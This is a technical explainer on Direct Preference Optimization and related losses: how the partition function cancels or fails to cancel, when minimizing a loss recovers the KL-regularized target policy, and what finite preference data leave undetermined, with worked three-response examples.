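# What preference-optimization losses optimize when the normalizer is dropped

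## The KL-regularized policy, its normalizer and the DPO loss

Preference optimization adjusts a language model using judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. The judgments come from people or other models, and developers usually apply the method after training the model on large amounts of text and on example answers. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores each response, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss, DPO, which depends only on probabilities that language models assign to the compared responses. Developers minimize it as in ordinary supervised training. Lambert's chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*,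 in an online textbook on RLHF, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or one of its variants.

Both procedures have the same target policy, where a policy is a language model viewed as a rule that gives every possible response a probability. The formula for the target policy divides by a sum over all the responses the model could write. Nobody can compute this sum for text, and DPO and most related losses leave it out. In some cases the sum cancels exactly and the loss still optimizes for the policy the developers intended, but in others leaving it out changes which policy the loss optimizes for.

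### The objective and its closed form

Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, and π(y|x) for the probability that policy π gives to y. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood after supervised training on example answers. At each prompt the objective is

J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The second penalizes moving away from the reference policy. Its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under π, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). This average is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and β > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two main reasons for the penalty: a fitted reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a single high-reward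 answer. They used β = 0.1 in most of their experiments and 0.5 for summarization.

A few lines of algebra give the policy that maximizes J. Start by putting both terms under one average:

J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Now write the reward as β log exp( r(x, y)/β ) and move it inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β E_π[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) ) ) ].

The inner denominator is never negative, but in general it does not sum to one over responses, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum makes it one. That sum is the normalizer,

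Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ),

and the resulting distribution is the intended policy,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Many papers call Z(x) the partition function, a name from statistical physics. Replacing the inner denominator with Z(x)·π*(y|x) splits the objective into two pieces:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π* is the unique maximizer. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states in a lemma that the identity holds for every policy. The normalizer therefore gives the highest value of the objective that any policy can attain at prompt x, which is β log Z(x). π* attains this value, and every other policy π falls short of it by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*).

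The intended policy is thus a reweighted copy of the reference policy. Each response keeps its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the division by Z(x) rescales everything to sum to one. A small β makes the reweighting severe, while a large one leaves π* close to π_ref. The rescaling is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it has no effect on the odds between two of them:

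π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = ( π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) · exp( ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) / β ).

DPO depends on this fact.

### Why the sum is out of reach

The normalizer Z(x) is a far larger sum than the ones a language model computes to normalize its token probabilities. A model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normalizing each step means summing over the vocabulary. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The reward belongs to the complete response, so Z(x) sums over complete sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of length 100, and every term of the sum needs a reward as well as a probability.

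Z(x) is hard to estimate by sampling. It equals the average of exp( r(x, y)/β ) over responses drawn from the reference policy, so a developer with a reward model could draw some responses and average, but the exponential magnifies differences in reward. At β = 0.1, a response with one more unit of reward counts e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much in the sum. A few rare, high-reward responses can then make up most of Z(x), and a small sample will usually miss them. Rafailov and colleagues look for a loss without the normalizer because estimating it takes a lot of computation, even with a fitted reward model. Estimation is harder still from a typical preference dataset, which has only two responses per prompt and no rewards.

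The model's output layer makes the token probabilities sum to one at every step, whatever the loss, so a model trained without Z(x) in its loss is still normalized. The risk is that training produces a distribution other than π*.

### From rewards to comparisons

To get from rewards to comparisons one needs a model of how judges choose. The standard choice dates from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the Bradley-Terry model the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

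P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp( r(x, y₁) ) / ( exp( r(x, y₁) ) + exp( r(x, y₂) ) ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Put differently, the log-odds of the preference equal the difference of the two rewards. A difference of ln 2 means odds of two to one.

The model makes a substantive assumption about judges, which Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, express as a condition on triples: the log-odds of preferring y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃, and y₃ to y₁ must sum to zero. If judges prefer the first response to the second with odds of two to one, and the second to the third with the same odds, they must prefer the first to the third with odds of four to one. If those last odds are three to one instead, the judges still rank the responses consistently but violate the model.

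Preference probabilities depend only on reward differences, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of the rewards at a prompt. Adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone to the reward of every response leaves these probabilities unchanged. It also leaves the intended policy π* unchanged, because the factor exp(f(x)/β) appears in both the numerator of π* and Z(x), and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove both results and treat rewards that differ by such a shift as equivalent.

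### How the normalizer cancels

The derivation of DPO runs the closed form backwards, from the policy to the reward. Take logarithms of the formula for π*:

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

Solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Any policy has one, namely β times the log of its probability for a response over the reference policy's. At the intended policy the implicit reward equals the true reward minus β log Z(x). Now subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt:

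r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

= [ β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) + β log Z(x) ] − [ β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) + β log Z(x) ]

= β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ).

Both brackets contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels exactly. This requires that the two responses share a prompt, and therefore a normalizer, and that the preference model depends only on differences between rewards. The normalizer also cancels for rankings of more than two responses to one prompt under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists.

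What remains is a formula for the preference probability in terms of π* and π_ref alone. Put a trainable policy π_θ in the place of π*, write y_w for the response that the judge preferred and y_l for the other, and choose θ to make the recorded judgments as likely as possible. The result is the DPO loss:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ],

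with the average taken over the dataset. Each comparison requires four numbers, the log-probabilities of two responses under two models. In the terms of Wills and colleagues this is binary logistic prediction, for which the best unrestricted predictor is the log-odds of the preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model those log-odds are the reward difference, and whether a loss minimized at the right log-odds also delivers the right policy is a matter of calibration, which always depends on the target one has in mind.

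A gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, weighted by σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). This weight is large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. Z(x) does not appear in the gradient either.

Rafailov and colleagues account for the missing normalizer by arguing that the change of variables picks out, from each class of equivalent rewards, the one whose normalizer equals 1. The implicit reward has this property because π_ref(y|x) times the exponential of that reward over β is π_θ(y|x), and these probabilities sum to one by construction. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) argues that because neither DPO nor SimPO, a variant without a reference policy, has Z(x) in its loss, training has no incentive to keep a good estimate of it. The two views are compatible because Rafailov and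 colleagues' argument concerns a policy that reproduces every comparison one could make at a prompt, while the 2026 paper's concerns training on a single pair.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well the loss optimizes the original objective when the true reward is known. They trained GPT-2-large to continue movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, and compared policies from 22 training runs by average reward and KL divergence from the reference policy. At every level of divergence, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward. This is good evidence that DPO trades reward against divergence efficiently, at least for a small model on a simple task. The experiment did not measure how close the policies came to π*, which nobody could compute there either.

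### An example with three responses

An example with only three possible responses to a prompt can be worked out by hand. Responses A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Response A has reward ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the other two have reward 0, and β = 1.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref · exp(r) | π* | Implicit reward at π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.288 |
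| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.200 | −0.405 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.133 | −0.405 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | Z = 1.5 | 1.0 | |

The reward doubles the weight of A and leaves the weights of B and C unchanged. The weights then sum to Z = 1.5, and dividing them by Z gives π*. This division reduces the probabilities of B and C by a third each, although neither has a negative reward, and keeps the odds between them at three to two. Every implicit reward is lower than the true reward by log Z = 0.405.

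The same number, 0.405, is the highest value the objective can reach. It is the average reward at π*, 0.462, minus the KL divergence from the reference, 0.057. The reference policy scores 0.347, because it receives the reward half the time and has no KL penalty. A policy that always answers A has an average reward of 0.693, but its KL penalty is also 0.693, so its score is zero.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges prefer A to B two times in three, A to C two times in three, and B to C half the time. DPO's formula gives the same probabilities at π*. For example, the implicit rewards of A and B differ by 0.288 + 0.405 = 0.693, and σ(0.693) = 2/3. Training can stop at π* because the expected gradient there is zero. In comparisons of A with B, the two thirds that A wins push toward A with weight 1/3, and the one third that B wins push toward B with weight 2/3, so they cancel. Adding 5 to all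 three rewards would raise Z from 1.5 to about 223 without changing the preference probabilities or the gradient.

Suppose instead that a developer scores responses one at a time and fits each implicit reward to the true reward, with no term for log Z. A perfect fit would need probabilities of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5. No policy can assign these probabilities, so training can only fit the rewards approximately.

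### Four treatments of the normalizer

DPO on two responses to one prompt is the case of exact cancellation. Other losses keep the form of DPO but compare items whose normalizers differ. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, examine methods for models that take an image m along with the text. To make such a model attend to the image, developers compare one response under the original image m_w with the same response under an altered image m_l. The reward difference then contains

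β log Z(m_w, x) − β log Z(m_l, x),

and this normalizer offset is in general not zero. The existing methods drop it all the same. The mathematics of the shared prompt no longer covers them, and the loss they minimize is not the one that the derivation gives. A similar remainder arises for agents that act over several turns. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) derives a normalizer that is the same in every state, but it enters the total at each step, and two trajectories of different lengths do not cancel it. Some losses put a constant in its place. By Zhang's account the practical version of SPPO, which fits a response's win rate, sets the normalizer to 1/2, and that of GPO, which fits a preference score, sets it to zero.

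A weaker assumption than equal normalizers is that the preferred item's normalizer is always at least as large as the other item's. If h is the difference in implicit rewards, the exact loss is then −log σ(h + offset), where the offset is never negative, so dropping it never lowers the loss. The developer therefore minimizes an upper bound on the exact loss. The bound can fail if the assumed order is wrong, and even a valid bound can have its minimum at a different policy.

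The remaining option is to estimate the normalizer. Losses on single responses cannot cancel it and, as *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) argues, must learn it explicitly. *FlowRL* (2025) uses a small network to predict it from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. Zhang treats it as a free intercept in a regression. The best value of this intercept is the average reward under the policy that produced the data plus β times that policy's KL divergence from the trained one. In the three-response example, with data from the reference policy and π* as the trained policy, this gives 0.347 + 0.059, which again equals log Z up to rounding. Sampling can also work better than the exponential suggests. In an experiment in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), four fresh responses per problem estimated a sum of this kind about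 as well as 128 responses drawn in advance.

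## When minimizing the loss recovers the intended policy

In the three-response example, the expected gradient of the DPO loss is zero at π*, but another policy might still have an equal or lower loss. To find out, we need to know which policies minimize the loss with unlimited data drawn from the true comparison distribution. These are called population minimizers, and for DPO we can work them out one pair of responses at a time.

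### The minimizer for one pair

Fix a prompt and two responses, and let p be the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂. Write h for the margin, the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. A share p of the judgments favors y₁, and each of these adds −log σ(h) to the loss. Each of the others adds −log σ(−h). The expected loss on the pair is

ℓ(h) = −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h),

and its derivative is σ(h) − p. The derivative is negative while the model's predicted probability σ(h) is too low and positive once it is too high. It is zero only at

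h* = log( p / (1 − p) ),

the log-odds of the preference. The second derivative, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), is positive everywhere, so there is no other minimum. Wills and colleagues prove this for any function of a prompt and two responses, whether or not it comes from a policy. If p is 1 or 0 the best margin is infinite. Otherwise it is finite, because the judgments that go against the majority push back.

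If response A is preferred to response B with probability p = 2/3, the loss is smallest at a margin of h = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The loss is 0.057 above its minimum at a margin of zero and 0.010 above it at a margin of 1. This excess is always the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, one with the true probability p and one with the predicted probability σ(h).

### Five conditions for recovering π*

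If a policy has margin h between responses y₁ and y₂, the ratio of their probabilities is the reference policy's ratio multiplied by exp(h/β). When h equals the reward difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), this is the ratio under π*. Once enough pairs have the right ratio, every pair of responses to the prompt does, and only one set of probabilities with those ratios sums to one. In the example, comparing A with B and B with C is enough. The ratios are 10:3 and 3:2, so the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 10:3:2, or 0.667, 0.200 and 0.133.

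The argument needs five conditions:

1. The two responses in each comparison answer the same prompt. Otherwise a normalizer offset remains in the margin.
2. Judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the log-odds of every preference equal a difference of rewards.
3. The comparisons link all the responses, which means that a chain of compared pairs leads from any response to any other.
4. The model class contains π*.
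5. The labels have their true frequencies. If judges prefer A to B two times in three, B is the recorded winner in a third of the comparisons between them.

The Bradley-Terry condition is strong. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, each with its own log-odds, but a policy over those responses has only 99 free probabilities. Unless the log-odds are differences of a hundred rewards, no policy can match them all, and minimizing the loss produces a compromise. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) combines this condition with the one on the model class by assuming that a single policy in the class minimizes the expected loss on every pair. The minimizer then does not depend on how often each pair occurs in the data, whereas a compromise gives more weight to frequent pairs. The condition on links cannot be met for text, because no dataset connects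 all possible responses, so the trained model has to extrapolate.

DPO needs weaker assumptions to match RLHF than to recover π*. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policy even when judges violate the Bradley-Terry model, in which case both go wrong in the same way. The proof assumes that the reward model's loss has a minimizer and that the policy is unrestricted. Each reward function then has a KL-regularized optimal policy whose DPO loss equals the reward model's loss for that function, and every policy arises in this way. A reward function that minimizes the reward model's loss therefore yields a policy that minimizes the DPO loss.

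The loss must also use the same reference policy as the objective. Agarwal and colleagues allow any base policy μ in the loss, and under Bradley-Terry preferences the minimizer is then proportional to μ(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Some methods drop the reference policy, which amounts to setting μ to 1 for every response. In the example, their minimizer would give the three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, whereas π* gives them 0.667, 0.200 and 0.133. The ratio of B to C changes from 3:2 to 1:1, although the judges' indifference between the two gives no reason to change it.

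### Fisher consistency and calibration

Often one wants to know only whether the model picks the same response as the judge. The natural measure is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. This loss is flat except where the pick changes, so its gradient can't guide training. Developers therefore minimize a surrogate such as the logistic loss, and statisticians have studied when this also reduces the 0–1 loss. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) quantitatively relates the expected 0–1 loss to the expected value of any nonnegative surrogate. Wills and colleagues take their framework from that paper and from a 2004 article by Tong Zhang on classification methods that minimize a convex loss.

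A surrogate loss is Fisher consistent if each of its population minimizers also minimizes the target loss. The logistic loss is Fisher consistent because its minimizer is the log-odds, which are positive exactly when p is above 1/2, so the sign of the margin shows which response most judges prefer.

Real training stops short of the minimum, but with a calibrated loss, a model that gets close enough to the minimum on a pair still orders it correctly. *Chapter 12 Convex Relexation of ERM*, a set of course notes from Binghamton University, defines a loss as calibrated if, for every p other than 1/2, the lowest expected loss with a wrong-signed margin is strictly higher than the lowest with any margin. For the logistic loss at p = 2/3, the difference is 0.057, so a model whose expected loss on a pair is less than 0.057 above the minimum must order the pair correctly.

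For convex losses, *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) quotes a simpler test from Bartlett and colleagues. The loss must be differentiable at a margin of zero and have a negative slope there. At zero, the logistic loss has slope −1/2, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − h) has slope −1, and the squared loss (1 − h)² has slope −2. All three pass, although they lead to different policies.

### Contextual preference accuracy

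Wills and colleagues apply these results to DPO through a measure they call contextual preference accuracy. It is the share of judgments that the sign of the margin predicts correctly, with half credit for a margin of zero. Since a margin is positive exactly when

π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) > π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x),

the measure records how often the policy has raised the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference policy. Its highest possible value is the average of max(p, 1 − p), because even a perfect predictor misses the judgments that go against the majority. If the three pairs in the example are equally common, the ceiling is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/2)/3 ≈ 0.611.

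Their main inequality says how far below the ceiling a predictor can fall. Write P for its accuracy, L for its expected logistic loss, and P* and L* for the best values that any predictor can reach. Then

P* − P ≤ √2 · √( L − L* ).

The proof starts with one pair, whose predicted probability is q = σ(h). The excess loss is the KL divergence between coin flips with probabilities p and q, so Pinsker's inequality bounds |p − q| by the square root of half the excess loss. If the model orders the pair wrongly, p and q are on opposite sides of 1/2, and the accuracy it loses, |2p − 1|, is at most 2|p − q|. Together, these inequalities give the bound for one pair. The bound also holds on average over pairs because the square root is concave.

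An excess loss of 0.01 allows an accuracy shortfall of up to 0.14, and halving that limit requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. The bound is nearly tight in some cases. For example, a model that gives A and B a margin just below zero loses 0.333 in accuracy on that pair, and the bound allows 0.337. With a margin of 1, the bound is loose. The excess loss is about 0.01, so the bound allows a shortfall of about 0.14, but the model orders the pair correctly and loses no accuracy.

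L* is the minimum over all functions of a prompt and two responses, a larger class than the differences of implicit rewards that DPO can represent. If the model is too small, or if preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, part of the excess loss cannot be removed and the bound stops improving. Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that, for restricted classes of continuous functions such as neural networks, no comparable guarantee relative to the best model in the class holds for all distributions.

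### Predicting labels, ranking responses and matching π*

Very different policies can have high accuracy. The table compares four policies on the example, with β = 1 and the three pairs equally common. The last column is J, the average reward minus the KL penalty.

| Policy | A | B | C | Contextual preference accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.347 |
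| Slight change | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.611 | 0.353 |
| Intended policy π* | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.611 | 0.405 |
| Extreme change | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.611 | 0.084 |

Raising the probability of A by one percentage point is enough for perfect accuracy. A model that answers A almost every time also has perfect accuracy, but its J is far lower than the untrained model's. Accuracy depends only on the signs of the margins, while J depends on their sizes.

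A third possible target is a policy that gives the preferred response the higher probability. Neither perfect accuracy nor π* guarantees this. Suppose now that C has reward ln 2 and that A and B have reward 0. Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(r) gives weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, so π* is 0.417, 0.250 and 0.333. Judges prefer C to A two times in three, yet π* still produces A more often. It doubles the ratio of C to A from 0.4 to 0.8, and raising the ratio further would increase the KL penalty by more than the expected reward. Wills and colleagues add that both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction.

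Putting the probabilities in the correct order is also weak evidence of a good policy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that two probabilities can be in the right order but almost equal, and that the policy can still give substantial probability to the worst responses.

The logistic loss recovers π* because its minimizer determines p itself. This property is stronger than calibration for the 0–1 loss, which only concerns whether p is above or below 1/2. The guarantee also weakens as the target becomes more demanding. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* measures ranking by the probability that a score places a random good item above a random bad one. In that paper, an excess loss of ε allows an error of order √ε in this ranking measure and of order ε^(1/4) in the index, the quantity through which the policy enters the paper's preference model. For an excess loss of 0.0001, these errors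 would be 0.01 and 0.1, up to constants.

### Logistic, squared and hinge losses

Azar and colleagues introduced IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which is based on the squared loss. With targets of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, the expected loss on a pair is p(1 − h)² + (1 − p)(1 + h)², which is minimized at h = 2p − 1. For example, when p = 2/3, the minimum is at h = 1/3.

The hinge loss comes from SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback). For h between −1 and 1, its expected value is 1 − (2p − 1)h, which falls as h grows if p is above 1/2. For h above 1, it is (1 − p)(1 + h), which rises. The minimum is therefore at h = 1 for every p between 1/2 and 1.

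| Preference probability p | Logistic margin | Squared-loss margin | Hinge margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |

With β = 1, the logistic margin for A over B gives a probability ratio of (0.5/0.3)·2 = 3.33, as in π*, while the hinge margin gives (0.5/0.3)·e = 4.53. The hinge minimizer assigns the three responses probabilities of 0.731, 0.161 and 0.108. It ranks A correctly but makes the ratio too large, because the hinge loss gives a two-to-one preference the same margin as a near-unanimous one. J is only about 0.01 lower than under π* here, but the error grows quickly as β shrinks. The hinge ratio is 1.36 times that of π* at β = 1, and would be more than 21 times at β = 0.1.

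The published SLiC-HF, as Agarwal and colleagues list it, differs from this example by leaving the reference policy out of the hinge and adding a separate term that keeps the model close to that policy. Without that term, its minimizer would set the ratio of A to B to e ≈ 2.72, whatever the reference policy.

The squared loss also reflects the strength of a preference, but on a different scale. For a single pair, the log-ratio of the two responses that minimizes the loss, measured relative to the reference policy, is (2p − 1)/(2τ), where τ is the weight of the KL penalty in IPO's notation. Azar and colleagues wanted this value to stay bounded so that the penalty would still have an effect when p is close to 1 and the log-odds are very large.

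With more than two responses, IPO compares win rates. A response's win rate is the probability that it beats an opponent drawn from the policy that supplied the data. The log-ratio that minimizes the loss for a pair of responses is the difference between their win rates, divided by τ. IPO therefore has its own intended policy, the KL-regularized optimum for a reward equal to the win rate. Azar and colleagues prove, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, that this policy is the only minimizer of the IPO loss if the data policy covers the same responses as the reference policy.

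That target depends on the choice of opponents, but π* does not. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are ln 2, 0 and −ln 2. If the data contain almost no C, the difference in win rates between A and B is 0.167. If nearly all opponents are C, the difference is 0.133, because both A and B usually beat C. So under Bradley-Terry preferences, IPO does not recover π* even with unlimited data. It would recover reward differences if preference probabilities were linear in them, with p equal to 1/2 plus half the difference. Agarwal and colleagues consider that linear model less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

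### How close an approximate minimizer comes

When training stops a little above the minimum, the curvature of the loss determines how wrong the margins can still be. If the loss on one pair is 0.01 above its minimum, the margin under the logistic loss with p = 2/3 can be anywhere from 0.40 to 1.00, while the correct value is 0.69. With p = 0.99, the range widens to 3.4 to 6.4 because the loss is much flatter near its minimum. Under the squared loss, the margin is within 0.1 of its best value for every p.

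Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a bound on the distance between the trained policy π and the policy π* that minimizes the chosen loss on every pair. If the excess loss is at most ε, the KL divergence, averaged over prompts, satisfies

KL( π* ‖ π ) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2) · (Cε/c).

Here c measures the curvature of the loss, and R bounds the size of the log-ratio differences that enter it. For the logistic loss, c shrinks exponentially as R grows. The constant C measures coverage and is large when the compared responses are a poor sample of those that π* would produce.

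Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect on a summarization task with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, using Gemini 1.0 Ultra to judge the summaries. With DPO's logistic loss, quality peaked at about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed, and the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell sharply. With the squared loss, quality rose about as fast and stayed high. At the end of training, they estimated R at 73 for the logistic loss and 4.7 for the squared loss, and c at 0.00066 for the logistic loss and 2.0 for the squared loss. Removing the reference policy from the squared loss made the summaries consistently worse.

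The experiment supports the curvature explanation but does not confirm the bound numerically. With R = 73, the factor e^R is about 5 × 10³¹, so the bound is too loose to be useful for DPO in this run. For the squared loss, a policy close to the minimizer is close to IPO's target, which differs from DPO's target under Bradley-Terry preferences. The bound also takes the divergence in the opposite direction from the shortfall in J, which is β KL(π ‖ π*).

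### When chosen and rejected responses come from separate sources

Many preference datasets do not consist of pairs that someone sampled and then put before a judge. Developers may take the chosen responses from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weaker one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, analyze a simple version of this, in which the chosen response comes from a distribution π_w and the rejected response comes independently from π_l. The minimizer of the DPO loss is then

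π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β).

They derive this without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. Counting pairs shows why they do not need it. The data contain "a chosen, b rejected" with probability π_w(a)π_l(b), and the reverse with probability π_w(b)π_l(a). The log-odds of a over b are therefore

log( π_w(a)/π_l(a) ) − log( π_w(b)/π_l(b) ),

which is a difference of two scores. Independent sampling thus produces labels that fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with log(π_w/π_l) as the reward, even if no judge ever compared anything. Pan and colleagues confirm that the minimizer is also the KL-regularized optimum for this reward. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the formula reduces to π_w, and DPO can do no more than imitate the source of the chosen responses.

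The formula works only if both distributions cover the same responses, since otherwise some ratios are zero or infinite. It is also not exact for pairs that a judge has labeled, because the judge's choice makes the winner and the loser depend on each other. If both responses in the original example come from the reference policy and judges then choose between them, putting the overall distributions of winners and losers into the formula gives an A-to-B ratio of 3.27, while the true minimizer has a ratio of 3.33.

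### The dispute over conditional equivalence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper at the ICML conference, argue that DPO needs a further condition. According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if π* gives the preferred response the higher probability in every recorded pair. In terms of the reference policy the condition is

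log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β.

The condition fails when the reference policy favors the rejected response so strongly that the reward cannot offset this preference. The example in which C has reward ln 2 violates the condition, since π* produces A more often than C.

π* minimizes the DPO loss in this case, contrary to what the theorem would imply. Judges prefer C to A with probability 2/3, so the loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of ln 2, which is π*'s margin. π* also has the loss-minimizing margin on each of the other two pairs. The reference policy's ranking does not affect this result, because the loss depends on the policy only through h.

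Yang and colleagues argue that π* is not optimal because slightly raising the log-ratio of the preferred response lowers −log σ(h). The proof is wrong because it counts only comparisons that the preferred response won. If the margin between C and A rises from 0.693 to 1, the loss falls by 0.092 in each comparison that C won and rises by 0.215 in each that A won. With the true frequencies of two thirds and one third, the expected loss rises by 0.010.

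This step of the proof also never uses the assumption that the condition is violated. The loss −log σ(h) falls as h rises for any reward difference and any reference policy, so the same reasoning would show that π* is never optimal, even in cases where it is optimal according to the theorem. The other half of the proof, which shows that π* is optimal when the condition holds, relies on the maximum-likelihood argument with true preference probabilities, which does not need the condition either. The appendix is also inconsistent, since one passage puts DPO's optimum at an infinite log-ratio and a later formula puts it at the log-ratio of π*.

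One-directional labels do make DPO's minimizer differ from π*, but for a different reason. If C wins all its comparisons in the data, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even if the reference policy already favored C. Such labels are a problem of finite data, and they violate the condition on label frequencies.

π* can indeed rank the rejected response higher, and this may be common. Yang and colleagues find that it does so for 45.5% of the pairs in their dataset, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The reward term in their condition averages only 0.20, while the log-ratio under the reference policy has a standard deviation of 46.69. Some of that spread probably reflects length, since each additional token lowers a response's probability regardless of its quality. Ranking whole responses by probability is therefore a doubtful target when their lengths differ.

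Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which subtracts a positive term from the margin inside the loss and so pushes the preferred response further up. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of conversational quality, CPO's length-controlled win rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. The gap was much larger when they first damaged the reference policy by training it on rejected responses from a fifth of the data, with CPO at 27.6% and DPO at 17.2%. These results support loosening the tie to a bad reference policy, but they do not show that DPO departs from RLHF, because the KL penalty in RLHF would tie its policy to the same reference.

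## What a finite set of comparisons leaves undetermined

Recovering π* requires comparisons that link all the responses to a prompt, which real preference data do not provide. With only two responses per prompt, the DPO loss leaves almost all of the policy's probabilities undetermined. If that pair has only one label, no finite ratio between the two responses' probabilities minimizes the loss, because the loss keeps falling as the ratio shifts toward the preferred response.

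### What one comparison fixes

In the three-response example, suppose judges compare only A and B. The DPO loss then depends on the policy only through the margin, which depends on the ratio π(A)/π(B), so lowering both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change the loss. With unlimited comparisons of A and B, every policy with π(A)/π(B) = 10/3 minimizes this loss. One such policy is π*. Another gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.077, 0.023 and 0.900. The two have the same DPO loss, but J is 0.405 for π* and −1.10 for the other policy, because the KL penalty in J covers all three responses.

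Comparisons of A and B don't determine the reward of C. If that reward is r_C, the normalizer is 1.3 + 0.2·exp(r_C), which can be any number above 1.3. Each value of r_C gives a different intended policy with the same ratio of A to B. For example, if r_C is about 4.07, the normalizer is 13 and the policy that answers C nine times in ten is the intended one.

The same holds for any number of responses. If we link every two responses that judges compared, the responses fall into groups with no links between them. A response that nobody compared is its own group. The loss can fix the probability ratios inside each group, but not the overall factor that multiplies all the group's probabilities. Because probabilities must sum to one, k groups leave k − 1 of these factors free. For text, if judges compared only one pair, that pair forms a group and every other possible response is a separate group.

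*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one equation with two unknown probabilities, and adds that the two can rise only until they sum to one but can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

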